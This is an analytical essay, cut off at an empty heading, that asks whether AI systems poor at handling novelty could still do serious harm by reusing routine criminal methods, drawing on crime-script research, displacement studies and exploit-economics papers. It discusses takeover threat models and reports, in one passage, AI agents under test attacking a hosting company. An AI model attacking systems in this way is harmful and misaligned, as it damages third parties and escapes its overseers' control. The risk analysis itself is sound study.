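# How much of the harm done by hackers, fraudsters and insurgents came from routine methods, and what that implies for AI

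## The question and the argument from precedent

Hackers, fraudsters and insurgents have done great damage with tools they bought, instructions they copied and old tricks. According to the argument from precedent, an AI system might do the same even if it is poor at novelty-handling, the ability to deal with a situation that its training, instructions or experience did not cover. The argument is a reply to one reason for thinking that AI systems pose little danger, which is that a system weak in novelty-handling would stall at the first unexpected obstacle and so could not do serious harm. Whether the argument works depends on facts about human offending, which criminologists, security firms and terrorism researchers have collected for other purposes, and on how far those facts apply to AI.

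### Why a weak system might stall

The worry about stalling has some merit. Finishing a long real-world task requires noticing, diagnosing and recovering from unexpected problems. Suppose that each step of a method has a one-in-ten chance of presenting an obstacle the system cannot overcome, independently of the other steps. A ten-step method then succeeds in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of attempts, and a fifty-step method in about 0.5%. But a system that often stalls can still succeed many times if it makes enough attempts. In a thousand attempts at the ten-step method, it would complete about 350. Only an obstacle common to all the attempts, such as a new defence that every target installs at once, would stop them all.

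Published arguments of this type tend to stop short of "no serious harm". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, comes fairly close. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) announced a study in which he and colleagues gave large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, tasks that were new to the models. After thousands of experiments, the team concluded that memory, fluency and the ability to follow instructions and examples explained what the models could do, and that the models could not master new skills without explicit instruction. Tayyar Madabushi inferred that people need not fear a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". He also granted that people could misuse the models for fake news and fraud, and his co-author Iryna Gurevych said the results did not mean AI was no threat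 at all. The experiments covered only models that existed by 2024.

Baum (2024) makes the reasoning more explicit in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. Baum listed six capabilities that an AI system might need to take over the world (amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity), added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic, and compared the list with what the language models of the day could do. They fell well short, though he allowed that later models might not, and he warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient. Listing what a harm requires and then checking whether the system has it is a good procedure, but the result applies only to the harm being assessed. Emptying bank accounts requires much less than a takeover, which may require new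 technologies and plans that survive intelligent opposition.

The same limit applies to *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which predicts that a general AI system will be especially flawed at things it was not meant to do, such as conquering the planet. A reply that appears with the essay is that developers may well train a system in many of the component skills anyway, such as strategic planning and influencing what people do, which would make much of the task familiar.

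Some sceptics of catastrophe still expect serious but lesser harm. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, but he predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example is from summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal.) The computer scientist Yann LeCun has drawn two different conclusions from the weaknesses of current systems. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reported that he dismissed the existential threat and pointed out that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost no agents can predict the outcome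 of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. A system that keeps acting when it should stop can do damage by accident. The argument from precedent does not rely on such accidents, because it concerns methods that work as the offender intended.

So none of these writers holds the strongest form of the claim, but people may infer it from their narrower arguments by treating "could not take over the world" as if it meant "could not do serious harm". Serious harm includes events short of catastrophe, such as deaths, a hospital losing its computers or the theft of many households' savings.

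### The reply, premise by premise

The argument from precedent has three premises:

1. Much of the serious harm that human offenders have done came from routine methods.
2. Carrying out those methods took little novelty-handling at the point of use.
3. An AI system with the same repertoire could carry them out.

If all three are true, an AI system that handles unfamiliar situations poorly could still cause serious harm. This leaves open how likely such harm is and whether a system that handled those situations well would be far more dangerous.

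A routine method is one that an offender already knows about, can obtain, and uses with little change. There is decent evidence that such methods dominate cybercrime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages, spanning over fifteen years, to study how people on underground forums have adopted generative AI. Drawing on earlier research, they describe a trade in which most offenders use ready-made services, code, website templates and fraud scripts. New classes of exploit, they report, rarely if ever originate in this trade and come mostly from academics, security companies and government agencies. In the 1980s and early 1990s, by contrast, they say a tiny population of fairly skilled people built their own tools and committed a small number of very harmful crimes.

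Hughes and colleagues set out to describe the underground, so they leave aside serious organised crime and hacking groups that work for states, both of which may be more inventive and more destructive. "Most cybercrime" also refers to how often offenders use routine methods, which does not establish how much of the damage those methods cause.

The premise about handling novelty concerns the point of use, which is when and where an offender carries out a method, rather than the method's invention. Someone with no ingenuity can use a tool that took a great deal of it to make. Criminologists describe many offences as crime scripts, ordered steps that an offender can learn and repeat, and a more complete script leaves the offender less to work out.

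The argument has a weakness, though, because an offender who used a routine method may still have met something unexpected. Someone using a bought tool can still notice that a payment has not arrived or that a supplier has cheated him, and incident reports seldom mention the small difficulties that an offender got past. Routine work can also be full of obstacles. Hughes and colleagues identify dull logistical work, such as administration, cashing out and dealing with customers, as a main barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and police and infrastructure providers are trying to make that work harder. Routine methods also don't work forever, because offenders who reuse the same material give defenders a pattern to search for.

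An AI system need not be inventive to be effective. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some objective much more likely without searching for novel ways to bring it about. The paper uses the concept to show that useful systems need not be relentless maximisers, but a system could also advance a harmful objective this way. Having "the same repertoire" as a human offender is still a demanding condition, because that repertoire includes accounts, money, contacts, sometimes the ability to act physically, and practical skill that no manual conveys. Records of human crime can show what the methods required of people, but only evidence about AI systems can show whether they meet those requirements.

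### New in what way, and to whom

People use "novel" for several abilities that do not always occur together in practice. Invention is devising a method that nobody has used before. Adaptation is changing a known method to fit a changed target or defence. Obstacle-handling is getting past an unexpected difficulty while carrying out a method.

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster buys a phishing page, a copy of a bank's login screen that sends him whatever customers type. He distributes links to it, collects passwords and takes money. Then the bank redesigns its login screen and starts requiring a one-time code as well. The copy now looks out of date, and the passwords it collects are no longer enough to open the accounts.

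The fraudster is adapting a known method if he rebuilds the page to match the new screen and ask for the code, and inventing if he thinks up a way into the accounts that no criminal has ever tried. Obstacle-handling starts earlier and includes simpler steps. He notices that the money has stopped, checks whether the fault lies with the page or the link, and decides what to do next. He may choose something that requires no adaptation by him, such as buying the seller's updated version or switching to a bank whose screen has not changed. If he buys the update, the seller has done the adapting, and the fraudster only had to see that something was wrong and that a replacement was on sale.

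An AI system that could do none of this would stall where the claim predicts. One that could notice the failure and fetch the update, but do nothing more, would be working again within the day. In this example, then, the system needs only a little ability to handle obstacles, because there is a seller to supply the update.

Researchers have tried to measure such abilities separately. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie an AI agent's performance on long tasks, and tests agents on small artificial problems aimed at each. In preliminary results, scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. This gives the stalling claim some support, since agents that adapted badly also tended to do badly on longer, practical work. However, repairing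 software differs from running a bought tool, and the correlation does not show that adaptability produced the skill at software repair.

It also matters who something is new to. The bank's redesigned screen is new to the fraudster but not to the bank's designers. The updated phishing page may also be new to him, but it is not new to the world, because other customers of the same seller have used it for a week. The whole fraud may be new to a victim who has never seen a fake login page. Novelty to the victim often helps the offender and requires no ingenuity from him. In the days after the redesign, some customers may not know what the real screen should look like and may type their passwords into the outdated copy.

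A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code or a technique that makes use of it. A known vulnerability is one that somebody has made public, usually with a fix available. An exploit for it still works on every machine that lacks the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix, so the maker has had zero days to protect its customers.

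The terms "zero-day" and "known vulnerability" describe how much time defenders have had, not how ingenious the attacker is. Someone who buys a zero-day exploit and runs it as instructed may not have to solve any new problem, while reworking a public exploit for an unusual machine requires adaptation. The flaw behind a zero-day may itself be an old kind of programming mistake in a new place. Once the fix comes out, the same attacker running the same code is exploiting a known vulnerability.

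### Measuring the part that routine played

There are at least three ways to put a figure on "much of the harm": count incidents, add up damage, or ask whether the harm would have happened without the new element. The three can give very different answers.

In a hypothetical year with 1,000 attacks, 990 use routine methods and cause an average loss of $100,000. The other ten use new methods and cause an average loss of $20 million.

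| | Incidents | Average loss | Total loss | Share of incidents | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990 | $100,000 | $99 million | 99% | 33% |
| Novel | 10 | $20 million | $200 million | 1% | 67% |

In the example, routine methods account for almost every incident but about a third of the damage. In general, if p is the routine share of incidents and the average novel attack does k times as much damage as the average routine one, the routine share of damage is p / (p + (1 − p)k). With p at 99%, routine methods cause most of the damage as long as k is below 99, but k is 200 in the example.

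The precedent looks overwhelming to a reader who sees only the 99% figure and marginal to one who sees only the 67%. But $99 million is serious harm by most standards, and that is enough to support the modest conclusion. The share of damage matters for the further question of how much danger remains if we assume that a system cannot produce anything new. Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. A single piece of malware that reaches 10,000 firms can be recorded as one attack or as 10,000.

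The remaining measure is counterfactual: whether the offenders in each of the ten novel attacks would have done the same damage without the new element, perhaps because a routine method would also have worked. If that is true of all ten, none of the year's $299 million in damage depended on novelty. If it is true of none, $200 million did. If it is true of five, $199 million of the damage, or two thirds, would have happened anyway, which reverses the impression from the plain damage figures that most of the harm depended on novelty.

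This measure rests on judgement, because nobody observes what the offenders would have done without the new element. They may or may not have had another way in, known of it, and bothered to use it. The result also depends on which element one removes. Removing every invention in a tool's history would leave hardly any crime, since somebody once had to think of the first phishing page. To assess what an AI system must be able to do, the measure should remove only the offender's own handling of novelty and keep whatever he could have bought or copied. An attack with a purchased zero-day might count as novel in both the incident count and the damage total, although the person who launched it only followed the instructions.

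## How crime scripts make offending routine

Premise 2 is that someone using a routine method has to deal with little that is new. Criminologists have written crime scripts to study what offenders do when they carry out a crime. The idea behind these scripts came from an attempt to make computers understand stories. In the 1970s Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, proposed that people store their knowledge of familiar events as something like a theatrical script. In their favourite example, a restaurant customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Someone who knows this sequence does not have to work out what to do in each new restaurant.

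The criminologist Derek Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), applied the idea to crime. He was interested in situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding and leaves the offender's character alone. People who designed such measures often knew only fragments of how offenders worked, so they concentrated on a few moments such as the choice of a target. Cornish thought that a full sequence, from preparation to aftermath, would show them more places to intervene. (Scripts in this sense are different from the lines that some fraudsters read out to victims.)

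### A car theft, scene by scene

One of Cornish's scripts describes stealing a car for temporary use. Dehghanniri reproduces it in *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, a doctoral thesis at University College London. Slightly simplified, the script runs as follows.

| Scene | What the offender does |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets a screwdriver and a scaffold tube, and chooses companions |
| Entry | Goes to a public car park |
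| Instrumental precondition | Rejects cars with alarms and chooses an older Ford Cortina |
| Instrumental initiation | Forces the door lock and gets in |
| Instrumental actualisation | Breaks the ignition and steering lock and starts the engine |
| Doing | Drives away and uses the car |
| Postcondition | Abandons the car by the next day |

The scene names come from a general outline, the "universal script", which Cornish used as a checklist for finding gaps in what researchers knew about a crime.

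These steps require very little fresh thinking on the day. The offender brings tools that suit a particular kind of car and avoids alarms by choosing a car without one. He can pass over any car that would defeat him because there are easier ones in the same car park. He still has to make small judgements that the list does not spell out, such as whether anyone is watching, which cars have alarms, and what to do if the lock will not give.

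Scripts come in variants, which Cornish called tracks. Eating at a fast-food counter and eating at an expensive restaurant are two tracks of the restaurant script. Joyriders who want a fast car to show off in follow a different track from people who take a car just for transport. Tracks belong to broader families of scripts. Mugging someone on the subway is a track of robbery from the person, which is one kind of robbery. Cornish warned against generalising too early, since a measure that stops one track may not stop another.

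Variants also arise within a single crime. Cornish's example was "ringing", in which thieves steal a car, conceal it, disguise it, market it and sell it. If there are two ways of doing each of these five steps, there are 2^5, or 32, routes to the same result. Real offenders probably have more than two ways of doing most steps, but only a few combinations work well enough to become habitual.

Branches like these let an offender get past an obstacle without inventing anything. Suppose each way of carrying out a scene fails one time in ten, independently of the others. An offender who knows only one way to do each of five scenes succeeds in 0.9^5, or about 59%, of attempts. If he knows two ways and can try the second when the first fails, he fails at each scene only one time in a hundred and succeeds in 0.99^5, or about 95%, of attempts. He still has to notice the failure and have the chance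 to try again, which may not be possible if there is a witness or an alarm.

### Obstacles and new scripts

Cornish described overcoming obstacles as the major task that a crime script has to handle. Waiters help a customer through a meal, whereas victims and police officers try to stop a crime, and the people, equipment and places involved keep changing. He therefore did not think that offenders carry out scripts mechanically. He thought that beginners have sketchy scripts, while experienced offenders have quick alternatives ready for foreseeable trouble. If so, a practised thief who seems to be improvising is sometimes relying on memory, because he or somebody he knows has met the same trouble before.

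Scripts grow as offenders practise, look for flaws in their plans and tell one another about failures. Cornish gives some fairly clever examples. Subway pickpockets watched people read posters warning about pickpockets, because readers tended to check their wallets and so revealed where they kept them. Joyriders began burning cars they had finished with. Cornish suggested that they copied this from armed robbers or terrorists, who burned vehicles to destroy forensic evidence, but that the joyriders may have done it mostly for excitement.

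In a British case from 1993, offenders in a stolen Range Rover used a radio scanner to follow police movements and then rammed several police vehicles in turn. The attack combined old methods in a new way. Cornish thought it likely that the offenders had originally bought the scanner to avoid the police during other crimes.

He thought entirely new scripts formed in much the same way, when offenders combined activities that had been separate. For example, a joyrider might rob a petrol station he happens to pass, and may then plan to include a robbery in his next joyride. In the 1980s, some people who knew how to use the telephone system secretly and for free took up computer hacking, where that skill helped them reach distant networks. Others can then learn a new method from accomplices or news reports.

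All this is consistent with invention being rare and most offenders using methods that others have worked out. But using those methods still seems to take some flexibility. Cornish himself called crime a "dynamic, sequential, contingent, improvised activity".

### What a published script can prove

Researchers have since written scripts for a wide range of crimes. In *Crime scripting*, Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021) reviewed more than 100 published between 1994 and 2018. An earlier version, in Dehghanniri's thesis, covers 100 original scripts for 62 types of crime, drawn from 61 publications up to 2016. Cyber-fraud was the largest category, with 20 scripts, followed by other fraud with 14, theft with 13 and terrorism with 12. Simple offences such as dangerous driving were often missing, so the collection leans towards crimes that take some organising.

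The scripts rest on mixed evidence. Only three of the publications relied entirely on data their authors had gathered, and eleven gave no information about their data. Many used court records, police reports and other material collected for another purpose. A court file may establish who forced the lock and who drove, but prosecutors have little reason to record minor setbacks, such as a first screwdriver that was too small.

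Most researchers seem to have written their scripts by intuition, and few checked them. One team used its script to prompt a brainstorming session on prevention, but had no comparison group working without a script. Another pointed out gaps in its own script. Dehghanniri found four articles that discussed whether the underlying data were reliable, and no attempt in two decades to test what scripting contributed to preventing crime.

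He also tested how much a script depends on who writes it. Twenty-one Dutch students, all new to crime scripting, each wrote a script of the same silent 33-second video of an armed robbery in a corner shop. They generally captured the main stages, but some scripts were far more complete than others. Trained analysts might agree more closely. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the number of steps or branches in a published script as a measure of how much the offender had to deal with.

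Ekblom and Gill (2015) argue in *Rewriting the Script* that researchers have confused the sequences offenders store in their heads with the sequences observers see them perform. This problem would remain even if every script were accurate. An empirical script, in their terms, describes recurring behaviour, while an explanatory script also gives the goals and causes that produce it. A researcher can have good evidence for the behaviour and still be guessing about its goals and causes.

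Suppose ten thieves all take old Cortinas from public car parks. They may have learned a routine from one another, or each may have noticed that old Cortinas had no alarms and worked out the rest for himself. An analyst would write the same script in both cases, although only in the first would the thieves be following a stored routine. In the second, their methods would be similar because of the cars and the car parks.

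Ekblom and Gill borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person is able to do, and performance, which is what he does on a particular occasion. Researchers can observe only performance and have to infer competence from it. Competence never gives an offender complete instructions, because he must also take in information about the situation in front of him. Even in walking, which is about as routine as behaviour gets, people shorten their stride on a slope and step around obstacles, so no two walks are identical.

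They add that offenders cope better if they know why a step is there. In their example, an offender is told to wrap a brick in cloth to break a window quietly. If he has no cloth but understands that it is meant to muffle the noise, he can use his coat, whereas he may be stuck if he has learned only to follow instructions exactly.

Cornish anticipated part of the objection. He offered the script as "a metaphor rather than a mechanism", and his purpose did not require a theory of the offender's mind. Better locks in a car park will frustrate thieves whether they learned a routine or worked one out. But the difference is crucial for premise 2, because it determines how much the offender had to do for himself.

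Premise 2 therefore needs narrowing. Crime scripts are decent evidence that offenders can commit many ordinary crimes without inventing anything at the time, since analysts can describe the methods and offenders keep using them, but they are poor evidence that offenders don't have to deal with obstacles. Cornish regards dealing with obstacles as a normal part of offending, as do Ekblom and Gill. Scripts also tend to leave out practical skill, such as the feel of forcing a lock. Failed and abandoned crimes would be more revealing, because they would show which difficulties stopped offenders and which did not. Cornish urged researchers to ask offenders about them and noted that criminologists needed to know much more about the ratio of failed to successful crimes.

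### When something blocks the script

Prevention schemes provide some of the missing evidence. When a council lights a street or a car park hires a guard, researchers can look at what happens to crime afterwards. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond by changing the location, time, target or method of their crimes, or by switching to a different type of crime. New offenders may also take up the opportunities that an arrested one leaves behind.

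Most of these responses take little adaptation. A thief who finds a guard at one car park and goes to another repeats the same script. If he learns to disable alarms because every car now has one, he has changed his method, which is called tactical displacement. Evidence of displacement is therefore not necessarily evidence that offenders are resourceful.

The best-known review of crime displacement is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). Of more than 200 evaluations of situational prevention, it found 102 that allowed some check for displacement. These contained 574 observations, because an evaluation might look at several places or several kinds of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, the opposite happened and crime also fell among targets that the scheme did not cover, an effect called "diffusion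 of benefits". This can happen because offenders overestimate how far a scheme extends, or because the remaining targets are not worth the extra trouble.

Displacement also tended to be partial. If a scheme prevents 100 burglaries on one estate and 30 more occur next door, there are still 70 fewer burglaries overall. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to make this comparison, Guerette and Bowers found that displacement, where it occurred, was on average smaller than the gain.

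The percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which doesn't show that the scheme caused either. Most older evaluations were not designed to detect displacement. They often covered only a short period and looked mainly at neighbouring areas, so they could easily miss an offender who moved across the city or found a new method a year later. Tactical displacement matters most for judging how well offenders adapt, but researchers know much less about it than about movement between places.

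Later reviews have reached similar conclusions about whether crime moves elsewhere. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed police work concentrated on particular places, such as directed patrols and crackdowns. They judged displacement "far from inevitable" and thought the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas. Researchers studying areas larger than a single crime hot spot have also found displacement to be uncommon.

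Interviews can supplement crime counts by describing what individual offenders did. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for *Burglars on Burglary* (1984), only 43% said that they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day, even though other houses must have been within reach. These are the burglars' own accounts, and those who gave up may have tried again the following week.

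Part of the explanation is that offenders, like everyone else, are most familiar with the areas around their homes and the places they regularly visit, and with the routes between them. Looking for targets elsewhere takes effort, and the risks are harder to judge.

This explanation draws on routine activity theory, in which "routine" refers to the daily lives of victims and offenders, not to methods of offending. Cohen and Felson, who proposed the theory in 1979, argued that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. If everyone in a street leaves for work at eight, the empty houses are easier to burgle, whether the burglar uses a crowbar or a brand-new technique. Evidence that crime follows people's daily routines is therefore not evidence that offenders use old methods. The theory does concern methods in one respect, since,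 as Ekblom and Gill observe, part of being a likely offender is knowing how to commit the crime.

The displacement findings give premise 2 some support for burglary, car theft and similar crimes. Much of the harm these offenders did before a prevention scheme began cannot have depended on a talent for adapting, or they would have replaced more of it afterwards. But the same findings suggest that fairly modest changes to the situation can often prevent harm from routine methods, because an offender who doesn't switch methods is dangerous only while suitable targets remain.

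Many of these offenders may have been able to adapt but decided that it was not worth the trouble. That matters for any comparison with AI, because tiredness and a belief in bad luck would not stop software that somebody has set to keep trying. Distance also matters less online. A hacker whose method fails against one company can try it on thousands of others from his desk, while a burglar who gives up on one estate has to travel to another and learn his way around.

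## Why hackers keep using known vulnerabilities

A hacker who can try one exploit on thousands of companies has little reason to replace it while enough of those companies are still vulnerable. Real attacks are concentrated on a small share of known flaws. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research in which attacks on web users involved only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Yet much security advice assumes that attackers will sooner or later use every flaw they can, so companies must fix every serious one.

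"The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model" offers an economic explanation. Attackers are "work averse" in this model if they will not build a new exploit while the old ones still bring a satisfactory return. The theory is about mass attackers, who want to control as many machines as possible and do not much care whose they are. It leaves out groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

### When a new exploit pays

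Writing a new exploit that works reliably takes a lot of skill and time, which the attacker must put in before he earns anything. Keeping an old exploit in use takes much less work. He has to disguise his malware from antivirus programs, which software can do in minutes, and replace any web addresses that defenders have blocked. Mass attackers seldom write their own exploits. They mostly take them from a shared pool, which an underground market helps to supply, so Allodi and colleagues model all attackers with the same aim together.

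An old exploit loses its value as owners install the fix. The number of machines still vulnerable at time t is

N·θ·e^(−λt)

where N is the number of target machines, θ is the fraction that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. Suppose that 200,000 machines have the flaw and that every six months owners fix 90% of those still vulnerable, which makes λ about 4.6 per year. Then 20,000 vulnerable machines remain after six months, 2,000 after a year and 200 after eighteen months. The rate is not far-fetched, since one study that Allodi and colleagues cite found that companies could take more than six months to fix 90% of their vulnerable machines.

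Suppose that after a year the attacker considers building a second exploit for $30,000, and that he earns a dollar per machine. An exploit for the same version of the same software would reach almost the same 2,000 machines, because owners who updated no longer run that version, so he would lose money. If he instead built one for a different version, which 150,000 other machines run, he would make a profit of $120,000.

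But the exploit for the different version might have been just as profitable a year earlier, so the example does not yet explain why anyone would wait. Allodi and colleagues give a formula for the waiting time:

T* = (1/δ) · ln( C/r − δM/(λ + δ) )

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, M is the number of machines that only the new exploit can reach, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. The wait gets longer as C rises, and shorter as r or M rises. The formula applies only if the exploit is expensive compared with the revenue from the extra machines.

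The formula is less reliable than the intuition behind it. In the equations, the old exploit keeps bringing in revenue whether or not the attacker adds a new one, and the new one's target machines are unpatched whenever he introduces it. An attacker who considered only his next exploit and maximised profit would therefore build it at once if it covered its cost, and otherwise never. Allodi and colleagues get a finite delay by adding a condition that ties his marginal profit to the revenue from a single machine. Real attackers may have more ordinary reasons to wait, such as limited time. The model seems safer for predicting which exploits attackers will prefer than how long they will wait.

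The main predictions are that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, favour flaws that are easy to exploit, and typically take more than 100 days to introduce a new exploit.

### The test on Symantec's records

To test these predictions, Allodi and colleagues used records they collected in July 2013 from the security company Symantec, whose software had logged attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. Nobody outside the underground can see when a criminal finishes an exploit, so the researchers measured the time between two attacks on similar machines instead. Each of their 2.3 million observations describes a pair of attacks and the number of machines that received both. In one observation, 52 computers in the United States received an attack on a flaw from 2003 and, 70 days later, an attack on a flaw from 2009.

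Attackers kept using old exploits for years. Until the gap between two attacks reached about 800 days, the later attack was more likely to target the old flaw than a new one. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

Allodi and colleagues also compared what attackers did next. They expected attackers to most often attack the same flaw again, less often attack a different version of the same software, and least often attack another flaw in the same version. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common for all four kinds of software they studied. The full order held for plug-ins. For office-type programs there were no moves to a new flaw, and for servers the two rarer patterns were too close in frequency to rank.

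Internet Explorer, the only browser in the data, did not fit the prediction. Attackers moved to another flaw in the same version more often than to a flaw in a different version. The researchers traced this to a single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, which became public 98 days apart. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearrangement of the exploit for the other, with different variable names. Writing it would have taken almost no work, and the model allows a second exploit when that is true. Without the pair, the data fit the prediction. The explanation is reasonable, although the researchers found it only after seeing the result. The second exploit is also a good example of adaptation that takes hardly any skill.

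The model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached, and less than 2% without controls such as the country a machine was in and how often it was attacked. The estimated effects were all statistically significant, but with 2.3 million observations even tiny effects would be. So the test supports the general tendency but doesn't help defenders much in predicting the size of a particular attack.

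The data may also exaggerate how conservative attackers are. Symantec's software could log only attacks it recognised, and it is more likely to have missed a new exploit than one that was years old.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may keep using known vulnerabilities for some reason other than aversion to work. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, and everyone else has to wait for them. The researchers doubt this because several sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not rule it out because they could not identify the exploit writers. Another possible explanation is that attackers struggle to find reliable suppliers for all the parts of an attack.

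All these explanations are compatible with the argument from precedent, since in each, attackers do damage for years with exploits they did not have to devise. But if the old exploits stopped working, attackers who had only been avoiding work would write new ones, while those without the skill would have to wait for somebody else to do it. Some evidence suggests that criminals can move faster when they need to. According to Allodi and colleagues, criminals who target chip-and-PIN bank cards differ from mass attackers in having a small set of methods that they update quickly.

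### Groups that choose their targets

A mass attacker can skip patched machines because there are plenty of others, but a group that wants one particular ministry's files has to find a way into that ministry. This is a reason to expect state-linked groups to depend much more than mass attackers on zero-days.

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, tested this by reading more than 500 public reports on groups that security firms class as advanced persistent threats. They built a database of 352 campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and January 2020. In 190 of the campaigns, the reports mentioned no software flaw. The usual way in was spear phishing, the sending of a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. The other 162 campaigns exploited at least one flaw, and 119 of those used only flaws already listed in the US government's public National Vulnerability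 Database.

That leaves 43 campaigns, or 12% of the total, in which a group used at least one flaw before its publication. Not all of these flaws were zero-days in the strict sense, because software makers sometimes issue a fix before a flaw appears in the database. The true share may be higher than 12%, because in 38 of the 190 campaigns without a known flaw, the reports did not establish how the attackers got in.

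The groups look more inventive if one counts flaws instead of campaigns. Of the 118 flaws they exploited, about 40% had their first known use before publication, and roughly another 27% within a month afterwards. The two counts differ because a flaw that one group exploits early can be used in many later campaigns, including those of other groups. The groups exploited an average of about five unpublished flaws a year. The number was higher in the later years, although there are also fewer reports from the early years.

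In one case from the database, a group known as APT12 had used the same backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access, for three years when the security company Arbor Networks published a description of it in June 2014. Another company, FireEye, then noticed that the backdoor had changed. But that August, FireEye caught the group emailing a Taiwanese ministry a Word document that exploited a flaw from 2012. The group had apparently changed the part that defenders had learned to recognise and kept an exploit that still worked.

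All this evidence comes from discovered attacks. In *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, a column on the study, Massacci and Di Tizio address the security researcher Richard Clayton's worry that such data may describe "dim attackers getting caught rather than smart attackers getting through". They reply that over a decade even smart attackers get noticed, citing Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software update. But these examples show only that some clever attacks are discovered. If clumsy ones are discovered more often, the database overstates how much state-linked groups rely on known flaws.

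### How much difference updating makes

If these groups mostly exploit known flaws, a company that updates its software quickly should be able to keep many of them out. Di Tizio and colleagues estimated how many, using five widely used products for Windows (Microsoft Office 2016, Acrobat Reader, Adobe Air, Flash Player and Oracle's Java software). They worked out which version of each product a company would have had in each month if it installed every update immediately, or one, three or seven months late, and checked whether each campaign could have exploited that version. The five products account for 44% of the campaigns that used a software flaw.

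Most reports gave only the month of an attack. So when an update and an attack fell in the same month, the researchers did the calculation twice, once assuming the update came first and once assuming the attack did.

| When the company updates | Campaigns that could get in | Odds, relative to the best case |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 22.2% to 58.3% | 1 to 4.9 |
| After one month | 58.3% to 63.9% | 4.9 to 6.2 |
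| After three months | 72.2% to 75.0% | 9.1 to 10.5 |
| After seven months | 86.1% to 87.5% | 21.7 to 24.5 |

If updates come first, waiting one month instead of updating immediately multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplies them by 9.1. The probability rises by a smaller factor, with a one-month delay increasing it about 2.6 times, from 22.2% to 58.3%.

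Even a company that updated immediately would have been exposed to some of the campaigns. Di Tizio and colleagues put the proportion at 22.2%, with a margin of error from 14% to 33%. If the attacks came before the updates, the proportion rises to 58.3%, which is no better than the more favourable figure for a company that waits a month. The benefit of updating immediately therefore depends heavily on the order of events within a few weeks, which the data don't show.

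The percentages also cover only part of a company's overall risk. They apply when a group has targeted the company and is exploiting one of the five products, and they exclude campaigns that need no software flaw. The researchers assumed that every campaign continued until 2020, which gives attackers more time than many probably had.

Still, the difference between 22% and 86% means that, on the more favourable assumption about timing, most attacks that would succeed against a company seven months behind on updates would fail against one that was fully up to date. Against the slower company, a group without new exploits could have done nearly as well as a group with them.

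Massacci and Di Tizio used the results to argue against the standard advice to keep all software up to date. A company that waits for a flaw to become public and then takes a month to update is about as safe as one that installs every update a month late, but installs only 44 updates instead of 357. They concluded that most companies are right not to rush updates.

Communications of the ACM, which carried the column, later published a reply, *Updates, Threats, and Risk Management*. It criticises the study's definition of an advanced persistent threat, "a sophisticated group involved in malicious cyber activities", because nobody can measure sophistication. The study's list of groups includes some that are after money, such as Carbanak, and others whose backers nobody has identified. The findings therefore don't describe only state-linked groups, and the groups that work for states could be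 more inventive than the average.

The reply also points out that attackers use software flaws after they get in, for example to gain an administrator's powers or to avoid detection. A campaign that began with a deceptive email may have relied on an exploit later, so some of the 190 campaigns without a known flaw may still have needed one. Those later exploits could have been old or new.

The reply disputes the study's premise that companies need more than 200 days to update 90% of their machines. It cites estimates of 60 to 150 days and notes that companies that run software for their customers online tend to be much quicker. Its best example is Ikea, which tested a fix for Shellshock, a critical flaw in software common on Linux machines, and installed it on 3,500 servers in less than three hours. Ikea had standardised its servers and knew exactly what it owned, so the example shows what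 a well-prepared company can do but is weak evidence about the typical one.

Neither side disputes that ordinary methods are common among these groups. The reply itself cites a 2021 Microsoft report that found the tools states use to break into networks are most often the same ones other attackers use.

### Breaches in 2025

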